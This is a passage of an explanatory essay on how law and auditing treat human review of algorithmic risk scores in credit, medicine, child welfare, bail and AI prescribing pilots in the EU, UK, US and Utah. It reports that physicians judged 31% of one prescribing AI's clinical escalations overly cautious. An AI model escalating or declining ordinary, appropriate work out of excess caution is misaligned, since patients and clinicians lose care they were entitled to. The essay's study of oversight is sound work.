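SCHUFA was a credit case, and it is uncertain how far its reasoning extends to medicine. Suppose a hospital buys a score that estimates each patient's chance of surviving intensive care, and doctors refuse a bed to 98 of every 100 patients below a cutoff. The score is automated, the effect on the patient is very significant, and a low score nearly always leads to refusal. Under the Court's reasoning, the score would probably count as the decision, even though a doctor signed each refusal.

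A sepsis alert is a weaker case for treating the score as the decision. Suppose a nurse examines 100 patients after an alert and a doctor orders treatment for 20 of them. The score determined whom the nurse examined first, but the examination determined who got antibiotics. Patients without an alert may have a better argument. If an overstretched ward checked only flagged patients, a low score alone would determine that a patient wasn't examined.

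Many hospitals also calculate scores in their own record systems, so there may be no outside company passing a score to a decision-maker. The gap that worried the Court would then be smaller, because the patient could ask the hospital for an explanation. The hospital might not know the vendor's formula either, though. A court might directly consider whether the doctor's own decision was automated in substance.

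A hospital would have good reason to avoid that finding. Article 22's stricter rules for health data allow automated decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and they require safeguards in both cases. A patient with sepsis may be too ill to consent, so without such a law, the safest course is to make sure that a clinician really decides.

### Why criminal courts fall under other rules

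The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR, covers the use of personal data by police, prosecutors and criminal courts to deal with crime. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

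The wording is close enough to Article 22 that a court could apply the SCHUFA reasoning to a bail score. If judges detained almost everyone the tool rated high-risk, the defence could argue that the tool had made the decision. But a government could respond by authorising the practice by law, as Louisiana did, provided the law included the safeguards.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would have listed the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. It kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the SCHUFA test for what counts as automated might well have continued to apply.

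The change has since lost support among governments. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the compromise text discussed in the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop it. The Council's presidency presented a revised version on 27 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In June the proposal was on its way to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the Council and the Parliament agree to change it.

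### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but has replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, a decision there counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, for example by calculating a risk score.

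The new law is also more permissive. An organisation may generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, so a hospital gains less freedom than a lender.

A separate set of rules covers police and other criminal justice authorities. These rules use the same definition and similar safeguards, but an authority can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected might therefore never learn that a computer made the first decision, and would have to rely on an official to review it properly without hearing from them.

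These rules depend mainly on the word "meaningful", which the statute leaves largely undefined. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. Its earlier guidance on AI required reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, to weigh it along with other factors, and to avoid applying it routinely. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit took effect.

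### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of a system as well as the decisions people make with it. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

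The Act classifies several uses of risk scores as high-risk. In criminal justice, these include tools that help law enforcement assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, and tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law to them. A bail score given to a judge would plausibly fall into the second group. The Act bans tools that predict crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits, but the ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

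Under the EU AI Act, medical AI is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval before sale. The Act also lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Simple points scores may fall outside the Act if they do not meet its definition of AI, although judges can defer to them as uncritically as they would to a neural network's output.

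These duties will take effect later than planned. The deadline is now December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in courts and emergency triage, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay is part of a package of amendments on which the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, Naranjo and Day report in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*.

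Article 14 addresses the right problem, but its requirements mainly concern what a person is able to do. A hospital could train its doctors, give them an override button, remind them about automation bias and still find that they accept every alert. Like Wisconsin's cautions, the reminder doesn't help anyone identify which outputs are wrong.

### When US medical software escapes regulation

In the United States, the doctor's ability to check a recommendation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Under a 2016 law, clinical decision support is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

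- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information about the patient or other medical information, such as treatment guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

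A program that adds points for pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and shows the points, could meet the last condition, because a doctor can notice a wrong pulse reading and correct the total. A score that combines hundreds of small decision trees is much harder to review, even if the screen lists the main factors.

The doctor also needs time to review the recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, so an alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, for example, counted as a device. The agency's revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient in some respects. For instance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

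This can make sense medically, since inventing a second option would help nobody. But exempt software can now give doctors advice that is closer to an instruction. The exemption depends on whether the doctor could review the reasoning and on what the developer intended. Software that shows its reasoning may therefore still be exempt even if every doctor clicks past the explanation.

### California's human reviewer

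California's privacy regulator has written the most explicit description of what a human must do. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas including lending, housing, employment and healthcare. From January 2027, businesses that use it for significant decisions must, among other things, notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

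A business avoids these duties if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. An employee who sees only the score and can do nothing but approve it would not qualify.

The rules apply to few of the scores described here, because they cover businesses and not courts, and California's privacy law exempts much of the medical information that hospitals hold. But a separate state law, in force since 2025, bars health insurers from letting an algorithm deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision.

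### How the tests differ

| Rule | Authority to depart | Understanding of the score | Other information | Actual influence of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Judge already has it | Five written cautions | Judge must cite independent factors | Must not be determinative, judged from the stated reasons |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Not enough if people rarely use it | Not decisive | Matters only if it changes outcomes | Central: does the recipient draw strongly on it? |
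| UK rules, with the regulator's earlier guidance | Required | Required | Required | Relevant to whether involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act | Required | Required | No express requirement | Not tested directly |
| FDA exemption | Doctor already has it | Basis must be open to review | No express requirement | Depends on intended reliance |
| California privacy rules | Required | Required | Required | Not tested directly |

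These differences matter for the insurance employee whose managers wanted stays within 1% of the forecast. She meets two of California's conditions if she understands the forecast and reads each patient's file. Whether she meets the third depends on what "authority" means. Formally, she can approve a longer stay, but she can't do so regularly and still meet the target. A regulator who read only her job description would call her a human decision-maker, but might not after seeing the target. Under the SCHUFA approach, her authority would matter less than what happened to patients with short forecasts.

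Testing for a score's actual influence makes it harder to avoid the law by hiring someone to approve every score, but the test can also wrongly cover people who use their own judgment. A doctor who examines every patient carefully might agree with an excellent score 97% of the time and have made nearly all the same decisions without it. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions matched the PSA in 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it. A high rate of agreement therefore does not prove that a decision-maker draws strongly on a score, and the Court of Justice did not explain how to separate agreement from influence. It accepted the German court's finding about what banks do, and a court dealing with a hospital or a bail tool would need comparable evidence of what people decide with and without the score.

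## How can one tell whether human review is real?

Suppose a risk score produces a wrong recommendation in 100 of 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each override 50 recommendations. The first overrides only wrong ones, so 50 errors remain. The second overrides at random, so about 5 of her overrides correct an error and the other 45 replace a right answer with a wrong one, leaving about 100 − 5 + 45 = 140 errors. Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%, but the second did worse than the score alone.

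When a decision has only two options, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are of wrong recommendations, and the override rate doesn't measure that share. Requiring a minimum rate wouldn't help, since the second reviewer could meet it as easily as the first. A careful reviewer can also have a low override rate. If the developers improved the score until it was wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would override it 1% of the time.

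### A fault in a child-welfare tool

The most direct test is whether reviewers accept advice less often when it is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to run this test on real decisions. Staff on the county's child-maltreatment hotline decide whether to investigate each case. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for each case, based on the chance that a child would be referred again or removed from home. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

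Because of the fault, the system sometimes read facts about a family as zero and showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those where the label was wrong. They also noticed some scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. More than half of the underscored cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others they investigated.

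The workers could still open the county's records, which often held the correct history, and they had learned the job before the score existed. Staff hired later might be worse at spotting errors.

A worker who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, because decisions based on the call and the records would agree with the correct score more often than with the faulty one. The workers probably didn't ignore the tool, since they investigated 58% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. But the results are better evidence that they didn't follow the score blindly than that they recognised its mistakes. Not all of the 57% were missed errors, because a call can justify an investigation whatever the score.

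An auditor should count errors in each direction separately. The hotline workers showed little sign of correcting overly high scores below the top of the range. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines as finding that judges tended to accept mistakes that were too lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too harsh.

This test requires knowing which advice was wrong, and outcomes alone rarely show that. A patient correctly given a 10% risk of sepsis may still develop it. In bail cases, many outcomes are also missing, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

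### Changing the advice but not the facts

An auditor who can't identify wrong advice can check whether decisions change when the advice changes and the cases don't, as when the US immigration agency stopped its tool from recommending release. An organisation could test this deliberately by withholding the score in a random sample of cases, as the Dane County trial did, and measuring how much less often decisions match the score.

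A large drop would show that the score influences reviewers, but not necessarily that they are careless, because a good reviewer should change some decisions when she learns something useful from the score. A deliberate experiment also needs many cases, and a change that an agency makes for its own reasons often coincides with other policy changes.

Jumps at a cut-off, like the one in Kentucky, are easier to study because past records are enough. On the hotline, a large jump in investigations between scores of 17 and 18 would suggest that the label was determining some decisions. The auditor needs many cases close to the cut-off and has to check that nothing else changes there. In Allegheny County, for example, the requirement for a supervisor's approval could cause a jump by itself. Reviewers may still depend on the score even if there is no jump, because a reviewer who copies the number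 and ignores the label would become stricter gradually as the score rose.

### Time, second opinions and planted errors

Time per case can show that no real review took place, as when an insurer's doctor rejects a claim in about a second. A longer time doesn't prove that the review was careful, because a computer log also counts minutes when the file is open but nobody is reading it. Checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated files is more informative, though even a reviewer who will accept the advice anyway needs longer to read those files.

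Differences between reviewers can show that the result depends on who receives the file, but only if cases are assigned more or less at random, as in the studies of bail judges. Even then, one reviewer may be more lenient than another without being more careful. If all reviewers have the same override rate, they may all be careful or all careless.

Giving the same files to two reviewers separately is more revealing. If each overrides 5% of recommendations at random, both will override the same recommendation in only about 2.5 of 1,000 cases. If they both override the same 30, they must be responding to something in the files. They could still share a prejudice, so someone has to examine the cases that both overrode.

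Researchers have planted errors in experiments to measure how often doctors follow wrong advice. An employer could do the same in ordinary work by mixing invented files with wrong advice into a reviewer's queue, as long as the system removed them before anyone acted on them. Some invented files should contain right advice, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect result. If planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones, the first reviewer in the opening example would catch about half of them and the second about 5%.

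Planted errors may well be easier to catch than real ones, since the person planting an error knows what is wrong and may make it too obvious. Reviewers who see many planted errors will also become unusually suspicious. Planting only a few avoids this but gives an imprecise estimate of the detection rate. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

### What organisations report

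Organisations usually offer much weaker evidence than this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, includes government survey figures on organisations that use AI. Of these, 84% said they check AI outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and both reviewers in the opening example could truthfully say that they check every recommendation. The regulator itself found that organisations carry out meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

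The ICO also notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" because a person is involved, so they don't count them as automated decision-making. Only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. That figure would be too low if some of the people involved merely approve the computer's output. The ICO considered giving detailed directions on which degrees of human involvement are meaningful and reviewing technical measures for compliance, but judged that this would be too hard to deliver and chose to clarify the main concepts instead.

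### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that the usual oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, of which 20 restrict decisions made solely by a computer, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. He argues that research gives little reason to expect people to provide the oversight these policies require. London police officers, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

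His second argument is that such rules make bad tools easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about errors or bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as Allegheny County did when defending its child-welfare tool. If that person can't reliably catch the errors, the public gets false reassurance, and a caseworker or judge may take the blame for a tool someone else chose.

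Green would still let agencies use some algorithms with human oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the tool. Human oversight would not excuse a tool that was untrustworthy or violated fundamental rights.

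The hotline workers and the intensive care physicians who stopped most of the unsafe doses are counterexamples to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges the hotline workers, though he also cites research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse. The counterexamples weaken his general claim more than his proposal, because if oversight works in some places and fails in others, there is good reason to ask each agency for evidence about its own staff.

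His evidence about judges has a different weakness. Much of it shows judges overriding advice in order to detain people, which may reflect a stricter view of acceptable risk. The later comparison by Angelova and colleagues supports him better because it held release rates equal.

Defenders of human oversight can also argue that it has purposes besides accuracy. A judge may show mercy to a young offender, as Virginia's judges did, or listen to an objection that doesn't fit on any form. Green accepts that discretion has this value. A test that counts only prediction errors would treat mercy as a mistake, so an agency would have to state what its reviewers are meant to do before anyone could test whether they do it.

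The most practical objection is that evidence about oversight is hard to get before a tool is in use. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff may treat an invented child-abuse call differently from a real one. Waiting for proof also does harm if people make worse decisions without the tool. A small trial, in which a person approves every decision until the results justify less review, could meet part of Green's demand.

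### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is using a staged trial of this kind for prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The AI does more than calculate a risk score, but the pilot shows how an organisation can plan to turn a recommendation into a decision.

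ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

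Samples of this size can detect common errors but not rare ones. The table gives the chance that a sample contains at least one serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | 100 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If physicians find no serious errors in 100 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. With 500 cases, the limit falls to 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians recognise every error. If they recognise half, a clean record in 500 cases rules out only rates above 1.2%. Physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own view may also miss errors because of automation bias. The company could measure how often this happens by planting errors, or by asking some physicians to choose a treatment before they see the AI's.

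Suppose that in the last stage the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them contains a serious error. The 10% sample would have about a 28% chance of missing all 12 errors in a year. Checking escalations and side effects would catch some of them, but not a mistake that raised no doubt and caused no immediate reaction.

The 95% agreement target is also less strict than it sounds. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The result also depends on how the company counts agreement. Doctronic, which runs an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions, said at launch that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five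 months, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The figure rises to 97% if approval by either of two physicians counts. But the second physician looked only at cases the first had questioned, so this method could correct a first reviewer who was too strict but not one who was too lenient.

Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious. If that rate applied to all the renewals the AI declined, overall agreement with the first physician would be about 85%. The same decisions could therefore pass or fail a 95% target, depending on whether overly cautious escalations count as disagreements. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

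The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. At that point, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. This record reflects the AI and the practitioners together, so it provides little evidence of how safe the AI would be without them. The same applies to Nolla's first 100 patients.

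Another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, has stricter conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on 250 requests reviewed in advance, then more than 99% on 1,000 reviewed afterwards, before monthly random sampling begins. Even 1,250 cases without a serious error would rule out only serious-error rates above about 0.24%.

Utah's terms partly address Green's concern about blame. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. But liability compensates a patient only after the harm. The campaign group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Carefully checking a random sample can reveal more about the error rate than having a physician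 approve every case without reading it, but it can't stop a mistake in a case nobody checks. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but with a sepsis treatment or a bail decision, the patient could be dead or the defendant in jail by the time of the monthly review.
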